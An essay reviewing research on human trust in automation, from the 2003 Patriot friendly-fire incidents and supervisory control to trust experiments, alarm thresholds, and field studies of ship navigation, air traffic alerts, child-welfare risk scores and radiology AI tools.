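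The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. A doubtful crew with a minute could have waited and still had time to fire, but less than ten seconds might have forced it to choose at once.

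About ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18. By then, commanders had told units to put their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode, so that it could track targets but not fire at them. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. According to the column, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, but in Hawley's later account the aircraft was simply in the wrong place.

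The two incidents had different causes. In the first, a crew accepted a wrong classification and fired. In the second, an officer did not know, or forgot, what the system would do once the launchers were ready, a failure of mode awareness much like those of the airline pilots. The F/A-18 was shot down even though the commanders had stopped leaving the decision to fire to the machine. They still relied on it to detect and classify targets, so this looks more like mixed trust than blind faith.

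### From firing a weapon to supervising one

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But people cannot control each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile quickly enough, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds.

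This turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors. Under supervisory control, people monitor a machine that does the task and step in when needed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this takes more skill than doing the task by hand. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including taking over when something goes wrong.

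Someone who takes over from automation usually faces an unusual problem and needs skills that fade without practice. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time. People also cannot watch closely for rare events, because even motivated observers cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens.

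If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and considers more than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, which requires a broad understanding of the situation. Bainbridge also points out the irony of training people to follow instructions and then expecting them to use their intelligence.

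Bainbridge argues from earlier studies rather than from an experiment on supervisors, but the argument fits Patriot well. Bainbridge concludes that when failures develop within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers cannot make it reliable, they should not build a process whose failure would have unacceptable consequences. The Army automated Patriot because crews had so little time to act, yet it relied on them to catch the system's errors in that same short time.

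### What the laboratory found

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory for help in 2004. In his email, he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance", their poor grasp of what was on their screens and their "unwarranted trust in automation".

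The laboratory's team spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and observing crews. They traced the problem to "undisciplined automation", their term for what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation. Tests since the 1980s had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets. Its developers tried technical fixes, such as better IFF and more artificial intelligence, but none solved the problem. They assumed, without ever testing it, that crews could make up for the errors.

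The Army also left these faults out of training and procedures. If crews did hear about them, they got little useful advice on what to do. Instead, they learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This culture grew out of Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds, which critics have disputed.

Training consisted mostly of drills. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to move and set up the equipment, and crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. Units gave key positions to their newest soldiers and moved them to other jobs before they could become expert. The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after 1991. The researchers paraphrased one officer's explanation as "we thought that automation did not require well-trained crews".

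Hawley had warned of the dangers of automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he returned to the subject for the Army in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994). A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. That is impressive, but it also means that Hawley had held his theory for 12 years before he examined the incidents. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board give his account some support, because they also criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

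The column contrasts the laboratory's diagnosis with Vane's, which it describes as blaming the operators. The contrast is less sharp in Hawley's other accounts. In 2007, Hawley wrote that Vane did not want another dissection of the incidents and asked how the air defence branch had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article *Not by widgets alone* (2011) adds that one of the two themes of the laboratory's original report was "automation misuse" by the crews, meaning over-reliance on automation.

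Both sides therefore thought the crews had trusted the weapon too much. Vane's phrase describes this attitude, and the laboratory explained where it came from. Given that cause, a warning not to trust Patriot would have achieved little while the Army still gave crews the same drills and reassigned them just as quickly.

Hoffman and Hawley later applied the argument to how armed forces buy equipment. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, which they wrote with Sarter and Matthew Johnson, first appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 28 June 2018. It rejects the beliefs that automation reduces the need for people, requires less training and reduces errors. Its summary does not mention trust.

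### Whether the crews trusted the weapon

No investigator is known to have measured the crews' trust. Most of the evidence is about what the Army taught them, and the sources agree on this. The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews were taught to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board reports that operators were taught to trust its software. But the crews may not have believed what they were taught.

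Vane's phrase is "unwarranted trust in automation" in the column and the 2011 article, but "absolute trust in automation" in Hawley's 2007 report. Only absolute trust would rule out mixed trust, because a crew could have unwarranted trust in Patriot's ability to classify targets and still mistrust it in other ways.

The launch at the Tornado does not settle the matter either. As in the general dispute over trust and reliance, the same action fits several attitudes. The crew thought a missile might be about to hit them. Even if they had put the chance at only 50%, they could still have fired, since waiting might have killed them. Their rules also allowed them to fire, and they had been trained to do it early.

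*Machine Failing* describes most of Patriot's identification problems as well known to both operators and pilots. Pilots were afraid to fly where Patriots were tracking them because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often. The operators' knowledge is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's finding that the Army had not told crews about the faults, unless crews learned of them informally. If they did, some may have doubted the system and followed it anyway.

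The incidents are also a biased sample. The Defense Science Board estimates that the 60 or so American and allied Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Some crews may have seen a wrong classification, doubted it and held their fire. An investigation of the two aircraft that Patriot shot down would miss those cases, so it cannot show how common blanket trust was.

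### A counterexample to mixed trust as the norm?

If the crews did trust Patriot without question, their trust would be a counterexample to the claim that mixed trust is the norm in complex work systems. Patriot was certainly complex, with several kinds of target, links to other units and a chain of command that involved both the Army and the Air Force. A norm allows exceptions, but this one involved the teaching of a whole branch of the Army.

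Defenders of the claim can reply that people need expertise and information to divide their trust, and the Army had denied these crews both. Weather forecasters soon find out when their tools are wrong. American Patriot crews could hardly have worked out when to doubt their system, because there were only 11 engagements among as many as 40 units in the whole war, and the crews had little training in recognising false alarms.

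This plausibly explains why their trust was not mixed, but it limits the claim that mixed trust is the norm in complex work systems to experienced people who know where their machine fails. The Patriot crews' lack of such experience and knowledge was also not unusual for the Army. Hoffman and colleagues call its methods of training crews and assigning jobs "traditional" and its personnel rotation "routine". If ordinary practices can prevent mixed trust, defenders of the original claim need to show that such practices are rare in other complex workplaces.

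The reply also needs to be testable. If researchers count a crew as expert only once it has mixed trust, no crew could be a counterexample. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how much experience and information is enough, then ask crews about each function separately.

In 2017, Hawley wrote that trust in such a system has to grow through experience and "will always be situation-specific". This is one of the requirements Hawley lists for using automation properly, and Hawley adds that the Army violated it. The incidents support this view of how crews ought to trust better than they support the similar mixed-trust claim about how people normally do.

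Situation-specific trust would also have had to be quite fine-grained. Nine of the ten launches at what the system classified as ballistic missiles were correct, but the one launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile was wrong. A crew who trusted Patriot to identify ballistic missiles but not anti-radiation missiles might have spared the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. To save the F/A-18, someone would have had to know that nearby radars could create false tracks, or remember that the system was in automatic mode.

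Mistrusting the system in every situation would not have solved the problem either. Hawley points out that crews who insist on approving every step could be overwhelmed by many ballistic missiles attacking at once. The Defense Science Board likewise thought automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. On the calibration view, too, the Army erred by teaching one level of trust for both situations.

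It is less clear that expertise would have prevented the incidents. According to *Machine Failing*, more experienced crews probably could not have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time or information with which to overrule the system. The British inquiry, however, thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Even a crew who mistrusted the classification had little to check it against, so they could only wait.

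### What changed afterwards

The first major change came after the second incident, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. There is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "under-reliance" for cases like this, in which a policy stops people from using a machine for something it can do. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction did no harm that time, but similar rules were still in force in 2017.

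The Army also changed the equipment. Some units were still keeping their launchers on standby, so engineers added a Weapon Safe feature, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires. Crews can then use the automatic tracking and still decide whether to shoot. The feature would probably have prevented the unintended launch at the F/A-18, but not the launch at the Tornado, which the crew chose to make.

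Training changed less. The Army began to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question and check the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was perhaps the acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The laboratory also tried out a course with a Patriot unit in which experts made crews practise difficult cases. The Armed Forces Journal article reports positive results but gives no figures. Units bought more of the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method.

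These changes gave crews some of what they had lacked, so later tests might have shown whether people vary their trust by function once they have the means to. In a 2006 trial of new software, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too frequent. But the crews had been poorly prepared, with many of the old faults in training, so the result does not show how crews with good preparation would perform. The evaluators measured performance, and Hawley reports no ratings of trust in separate functions. As of 2017, training was still not much longer, soldiers still changed jobs before becoming experts, and crews still made errors like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script.

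## Whether trust in one function spreads to others

The mixed-trust claim assumes that people can lose trust in one function of a machine without losing trust in the rest. No investigator is known to have asked the Patriot crews about this, but an experimenter can make one function fail and then ask people about the others. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, has failed. A driver who loses trust only in the cruise control has "component-specific" trust, while one who also loses trust in the car's other automated systems has "system-wide" trust. Lopez and colleagues wrote that it was still unresolved which kind people have, about 30 years after the early experiments.

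### Faults in a simulated milk plant

The experiments that favour component-specific trust used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve sorts what comes out. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, hotter milk is discarded, and cooler milk goes back to the start. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They can set the pump's flow by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

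In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), the pump could deliver a different flow from the one requested, or its display could show the wrong flow. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and translated the original questionnaire for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). After each run, operators used a 100-millimetre scale to rate their trust in the pump's ability to respond accurately, in its display and in the pump overall.

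Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component also lowered trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the plant or in other systems. The independent component was probably the valve, since Lee notes that the original experiment found no significant effect there. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust in the automation, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance.

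This evidence only partly supports the mixed-trust claim, because operators separated their trust by component but not by function, and many examples of mixed trust involve functions of a single machine. A pilot who doubts the autopilot in a late runway change might therefore also trust it less to hold altitude. This depends largely on what the pilot regards as one component. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied, for example, saw two systems where engineers had designed one.

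John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant with three automatic controllers. Lee and See note that here too, a fault in one controller left trust in the similar but independent ones intact. A further analysis, from 1994, compared operators' trust ratings for the three controllers with each other and with operators' confidence in their own manual control. Trust was specific to each controller rather than a single attitude to the plant, and it was independent of self-confidence.

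John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that some operators used the automatic controllers more or less than their trust and self-confidence predicted, and that these personal biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. An operator can therefore have separate levels of trust in three controllers and still lean towards using all of them, or none.

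The timing of the ratings also matters. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reports that when faults continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then gradually recovered, even though the faults did not stop. An experimenter who asks about trust in the other controllers right after the first fault could miss distrust that takes several trials to spread.

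These results come from small groups. Jieun Lee's repeat of Muir and Moray's experiment had 12 students, more than the original, but Lee analysed only nine because the other three let the plant crash. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". But in the published version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues tried to replicate a different finding, about whether trust begins with faith in the machine. Lee asked only about the pump, so the repeat could not show whether distrust spreads to the valve.

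The repeat tested whether distrust spreads within the pump, but the result was unclear. Random errors in the display lowered overall trust in the pump from 83 to 75 out of 100. Neither kind of error had a statistically significant effect on the separate ratings of the pump's response and its display. Nine of the 12 students noticed that something was wrong but could not tell control errors from display errors. People who cannot locate a fault cannot limit their distrust to it, which might also explain why distrust spread within the pump in the original experiment.

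### One bad aid among good ones

David Keller and Stephen Rice reached the opposite conclusion with a different task. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) began this line of research. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids in the 2009 paper were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could agree with them or ignore them. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

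With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of which had perfect aids, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight, with at most one imperfect aid. Distrust spread in both experiments. In the eight-gauge experiment, it spread more when the bad aid gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

If people pooled the aids, trusting each one according to the group's average reliability, a bad aid should reduce trust in the good ones less as the number of good ones grows. With one aid that is right 70% of the time and one that is always right, the average is 85%, so trust in the good aid would fall by 15 points. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the average is 96.25%, so trust in each good aid would fall by less than four points, while trust in the bad aid would rise by more than 26. For eight gauges, the greater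 danger from pooling is therefore too much trust in the bad aid, although Rice and colleagues mainly discuss the loss of trust in the good ones.

Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In one, 94 Americans imagined a flight, and some read a version in which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Everyone rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat video screen, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, which for some had a faulty low-fuel light, and rated their trust in the light, cruise control, reversing camera, power steering and brakes. In both surveys, trust was lower after a failure, and Rice and colleagues conclude that it also fell for the devices that had not failed.

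Their main statistical test does not fully support this conclusion, because it averages trust over all five devices, including the one that failed. If trust in the masks fell by four points and nothing else changed, the average would still fall by 0.8. The effect of the failure also varied significantly between devices, which suggests that people did not treat the aeroplane or the car as a single unit.

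Participants who reported negative feelings when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that still worked. These feelings explained 21% of the variation in that loss in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Gender, age, income and familiarity with automation did not help predict it. Rice and colleagues call system-wide trust "undoubtedly a powerful influence", which is hard to reconcile with Hoffman and colleagues' "undoubtedly the norm".

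The two claims conflict less than their wording suggests, because a loss of trust can spread without becoming mistrust. Suppose a passenger's trust in the masks falls from +2 to −2 and their trust in the autopilot falls from +2 to +1. The loss has spread, but the passenger still trusts the autopilot and mistrusts the masks, which is mixed trust. To refute the mixed-trust claim, researchers would have to find that one failure usually lowers trust in the other functions to below neutral.

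### What might decide how far distrust spreads

One explanation for the different results is that people consider whether the functions could have failed for the same reason. After one device fails, let s be the chance that the cause also affects a second device, and q the chance that the second device is faulty for some other reason. Then:

Chance that the second device is faulty = s + (1 − s)q

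If one device fails and a second, which normally has a 2% chance of failing, shares nothing with it, the second device's chance of failing stays at 2%. If there is a 30% chance that the first failure had a cause that would also make the second device fail, that figure rises to about 31%, and someone who still trusts the second device as much as before is making a mistake. By this reasoning, it is reasonable to distrust a pump's display after its control fails, because one fault could affect both. A passenger might likewise suspect that an airline that neglects its oxygen masks also neglects its flaps.

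This cannot justify all the spread of trust in the gauge experiments, where some aids were perfect however the others performed. But participants who saw a row of similar aids had some reason to suspect a common design. The milk plant's pump and valve do visibly different jobs, which makes it easier to judge each separately. As Lee and See argue, the specificity of trust depends partly on what the display shows operators.

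Workload might also encourage people to judge the aids as a group, since forming and remembering a separate opinion of each one takes attention. Keller and Rice's participants had to fly while they watched the gauges. However, Rice and Geels removed the flying task and still found that distrust spread, so a second task cannot be the whole explanation.

Practice is another possible explanation. Jieun Lee's students did at least eight training sessions before the experiment began, while the survey respondents had read one short story about a failure. Experienced operators have had time to learn which faults occur together. Riley (1996) found that pilots trusted automation more than students did, but that does not show whether pilots' trust is more specific to individual functions. Rice and colleagues ask whether trained pilots would respond as their survey participants did.

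The two groups of experiments also measured different things. Operators of the milk plant rated their trust in each component, whereas the original evidence for system-wide trust came from behaviour. A participant might know that the left aid is better than the right one but check both because a single rule is easier to follow. Their behaviour would then suggest system-wide trust even though they trusted the two aids differently. An experimenter could test for this by asking participants to estimate each aid's reliability and comparing the estimates with what they do.

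If shared causes and displays matter, distrust of one chatbot function should spread easily to others. The same model answers algebra questions and requests to count the mugs in a photograph, and both answers appear in the same window in the same style. Users have few signs that its competence differs between the two. This prediction is based on experiments on pumps and gauges. To test it, researchers would need to give users a model that fails at one kind of task and then record their trust in it for others.

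### Why even one alarm can deserve mixed trust

The user of an alarm has to decide what to do when it sounds and what to do when it is silent, even though the alarm seems to have only one function. Suppose an alarm monitors 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events such as fires. It detects 95 of the events and sounds falsely in 5% of the other cases, or 495 times. It is therefore right 16% of the 590 times it sounds. It misses five events, so it is right more than 99.9% of the 9,410 times it is silent.

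Doubting its alarms while trusting its silence is therefore justified mixed trust in a single device.

Mistrust of the alarm is not a reason to ignore it. Suppose that a check always finds a real event in time. Checking after an alarm is then worthwhile if missing an event is more than 590/95, or about 6.2, times as bad as making a check. Checking during silence is worthwhile only if the ratio is more than 9,410/5, or 1,882. Between those limits, the user should check after every alarm, despite expecting to find nothing, and should not check when the alarm is silent.

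Lee and See describe Meyer's (2001) distinction between two responses to automation. Acting when a warning sounds is often called "compliance", and doing nothing while a system indicates that all is well is called "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. Meyer found that people were more cautious about automation that signalled a need to act than about automation that indicated all was well.

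Designers can change how much of each kind of trust an alarm deserves by adjusting its threshold. In the table, the stricter setting catches 80% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is no real event.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real events missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Right when it sounds | 16% | 45% |
| Right when it is silent | 99.95% | 99.80% |
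| Right overall | 95.0% | 98.8% |

On the strict setting, the alarm is more believable when it sounds, but it misses four times as many events. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which setting is better, since a device that never sounded would be right 99% of the time.

Distrust can also spread between an alarm's sound and its silence. A user who is tired of false alarms may disconnect the device, and so lose the reassurance its silence gave. False alarms probably spread distrust more than misses do, because they are so noticeable. With the sensitive setting, the user would experience 495 false alarms for every five missed events, and might never find out about some of the misses.

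### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Someone who trusts an alarm's silence but distrusts its sound has no obvious place on a scale that runs from distrust to trust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury assumed such a scale in their 2000 questionnaire, the most widely used one on trust in automation, so researchers often reverse its distrust scores. According to Lewis and colleagues, the three designers asked people for words related to trust, grouped the words into clusters and developed the questionnaire's statements from them.

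Spain and colleagues, and later Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, separated trust from distrust using factor analysis, which looks for groups of questionnaire statements whose answers rise and fall together. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) therefore recommends that researchers consider both, and argues that some distrust is warranted when an AI system is untrustworthy.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) give a practical reason for the distinction in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Lower trust makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice, but also its correct advice. To reject only the wrong advice, users need to recognise when they have reason not to rely on the machine, which is closer to vigilance than to low trust.

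A factor analysis can find separate trust and distrust factors even when people have only one attitude, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Suppose that half the variation in answers to each statement comes from a single attitude, 20% from this habit of agreeing and 30% from chance. Answers to two trust statements then have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. For a trust statement and a distrust statement, the attitude moves the answers in opposite directions while the habit moves them in the same direction, so the correlation is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Without the habit, the two correlations would be the same size with opposite signs. A factor analysis of these answers would find two factors with a correlation of about −0.43.

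Cronbach's alpha, the usual check of a questionnaire's consistency, would not detect the problem. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, explain that alpha assumes a single factor and rises with the number of statements. They want a value above 0.8 for a well-established scale. With seven trust statements, five reverse-scored distrust statements and the correlations above, alpha would be about 0.92, so a researcher who looked only at alpha could easily conclude that the questionnaire measured one thing.

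A driver could score high on both trust and distrust because the brakes are excellent and the cruise control is erratic, or because the driver feels both hopeful and wary about the cruise control alone. High scores on both therefore would not show that trust differs by function. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by giving drivers the whole questionnaire once for each function.

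## Over-reliance and under-reliance in other workplaces

Experimenters who break a simulated pump know exactly when people should stop relying on it. Researchers who study people at work rarely know this, but they can observe people who have used the same machine for months or years and who have something to lose. Such evidence exists for a ship's officers, air traffic controllers, child-welfare screeners, hospital radiologists and software developers who supervise AI agents.

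### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives an hour-by-hour account based largely on the officers' testimony.

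According to a letter from the NTSB (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot kept using these positions because its programmers had not made it check whether they were valid. As a result, it stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest. The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It could also have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

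That evening the chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The radar showed an object at about the right time, bearing and distance, so he took it for the buoy, although he could not see it because of glare from the sun. The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which a ship in the shipping lanes would not normally see, but he did nothing. When the next buoy did not appear, he told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

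If that explanation is honest, the second officer trusted the GPS and doubted the radar. This is mixed trust, but he trusted the wrong instrument, so he over-relied on the GPS and under-relied on the radar in a single decision.

The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, but the second officer did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the error grew steadily, it was already about 14 miles by 17:00, and Loran-C should have put the ship to the west-southwest. The officers had reason to make their checks sound better than they were, so their testimony is weak evidence of how they used the instruments.

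Both officers relied on the GPS, despite their different levels of experience. The chief officer had been at sea since 1971 and had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this ship, while the second officer had been standing watch alone for only about three weeks. Neither had served on another ship with an integrated bridge, which links the navigation instruments and autopilot. The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance as part of the probable cause, along with poor training by the company and faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures.

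### Controllers who acted before the alert

Air traffic controllers get conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close together. Many of these alerts are false, which might lead controllers to start ignoring the true ones, a "cry wolf" effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar recordings of the traffic around 497 alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close together.

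Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. Two of the co-authors, Rice and David Keller, had run the gauge experiments in which distrust spread, so they were not predisposed to find this result. But the study compared only five facilities and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

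Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often responded before the alert sounded. This probably explains the result, because a controller who is already watching two aircraft converge does not need the alert. It also makes the recordings a poor measure of trust, because a controller who thought the alerts worthless but watched the traffic carefully would have produced the same data as one who valued them as a backup.

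False alerts can be even more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities that handle aircraft en route. They based this estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers ignored the right alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace to be false. With only two true alerts, controllers there had almost no chance to learn when to trust one.

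### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline. The hotline's screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The score ran from 1 to 20 and came from models that used public records to predict whether a child would be reported again or removed from home. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

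A software fault made the tool read some of the records as zero and sometimes display the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. This is unusually good field evidence because the researchers knew when the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced.

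Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgment, investigating 66% of the cases that carried the label but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

How selective someone's reliance is can be expressed as a difference:

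Selectivity = share followed when the machine is right − share followed when it is wrong

Accepting everything and refusing everything both give a selectivity of zero, and perfect selectivity is 100 percentage points. The screeners investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved the label, and the score they saw made little difference to that rate. Their selectivity for the label was roughly 71 − 57 = 14 points.

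The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they received in that range, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners were right to refer them. The screeners were much less likely to notice when a score was too high, except at the top of the scale.

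If screeners investigated the highest-risk cases equally often whatever score they saw, it is unclear why their investigation rate for these cases rose by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived. Perhaps its introduction encouraged them to use the records behind the score more.

These figures are not error rates. A case wrongly labelled mandatory might have a correct score of 17, which is still high. Some recalculated scores also used information that changed after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener may accept the risk estimate but have other reasons not to investigate, such as what the caller said.

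The screeners could look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job once such a tool is in use will do as well. They cannot tell from their data, and they do not report how individual screeners differed.

### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on more than 1,000 cases. Each department had a different AI tool, but all the tools were based on neural networks and none could explain its results. The radiologists were supposed to form their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases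 the two disagreed.

Radiologists looking for lung cancer took disagreements with the tool seriously. When it circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to the diagnosis. These radiologists regularly changed their minds in this way, and felt more confident even when they overruled the tool.

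Breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool after a quick look. On a typical day, they each saw more than 100 patients and spent less than three minutes per patient. The radiologists who estimated the age of children's bones were initially enthusiastic about their tool, which filled in the report automatically, but they also rarely changed their opinion to match its estimate. They had only one X-ray and a book of standard images to check the estimate against, and they could not see how the tool arrived at results as precise as "11 years 8 months".

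Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that these two departments either ignored the AI or accepted it blindly. Nearly all their detailed examples show radiologists ignoring it, so the evidence of blind acceptance is much weaker. It is also unclear whether the radiologists should have paid more attention to the AI. In one case, the breast tool had not marked a spot that worried a radiologist. A colleague who examined new images a week later thought the spot was benign, in line with the tool's result, but nobody followed the patient for long enough to be certain.

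Some individual radiologists had mixed trust. One said the breast tool detected small calcium deposits "better than I do" but also marked many that did not matter. Another would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool rated the area normal. That refusal might come from doubt about the tool, or from the consequences of missing a cancer, as the rule for reliance without trust would predict.

Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Departments differed much more, and Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that these differences depended on time pressure, what else radiologists could examine, and whether the tool reduced their uncertainty. These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, since each department dealt with a different disease and used different images and software.

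### Five years with one radiology tool

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses more recent hospital data, covering many more cases, to study a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced the tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data run to August 2024 and include 389 radiologists, of whom 187 read scans after the tool arrived.

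Radiologists agreed with the tool on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. Agreement rates can differ in this way even when people don't rely on the tool. Someone who ignored it and diagnosed a clot in a random tenth of scans would agree with 90% of its negative results and only 10% of its flags. The difference therefore doesn't show that the radiologists trusted negative results more than flags, though doing so would be reasonable for a rare condition, as the alarm calculation showed.

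Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the tool's flags in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations: radiologists learned how good the tool was, they began deferring to it too much, or the hospital's incentives encouraged them to agree with it.

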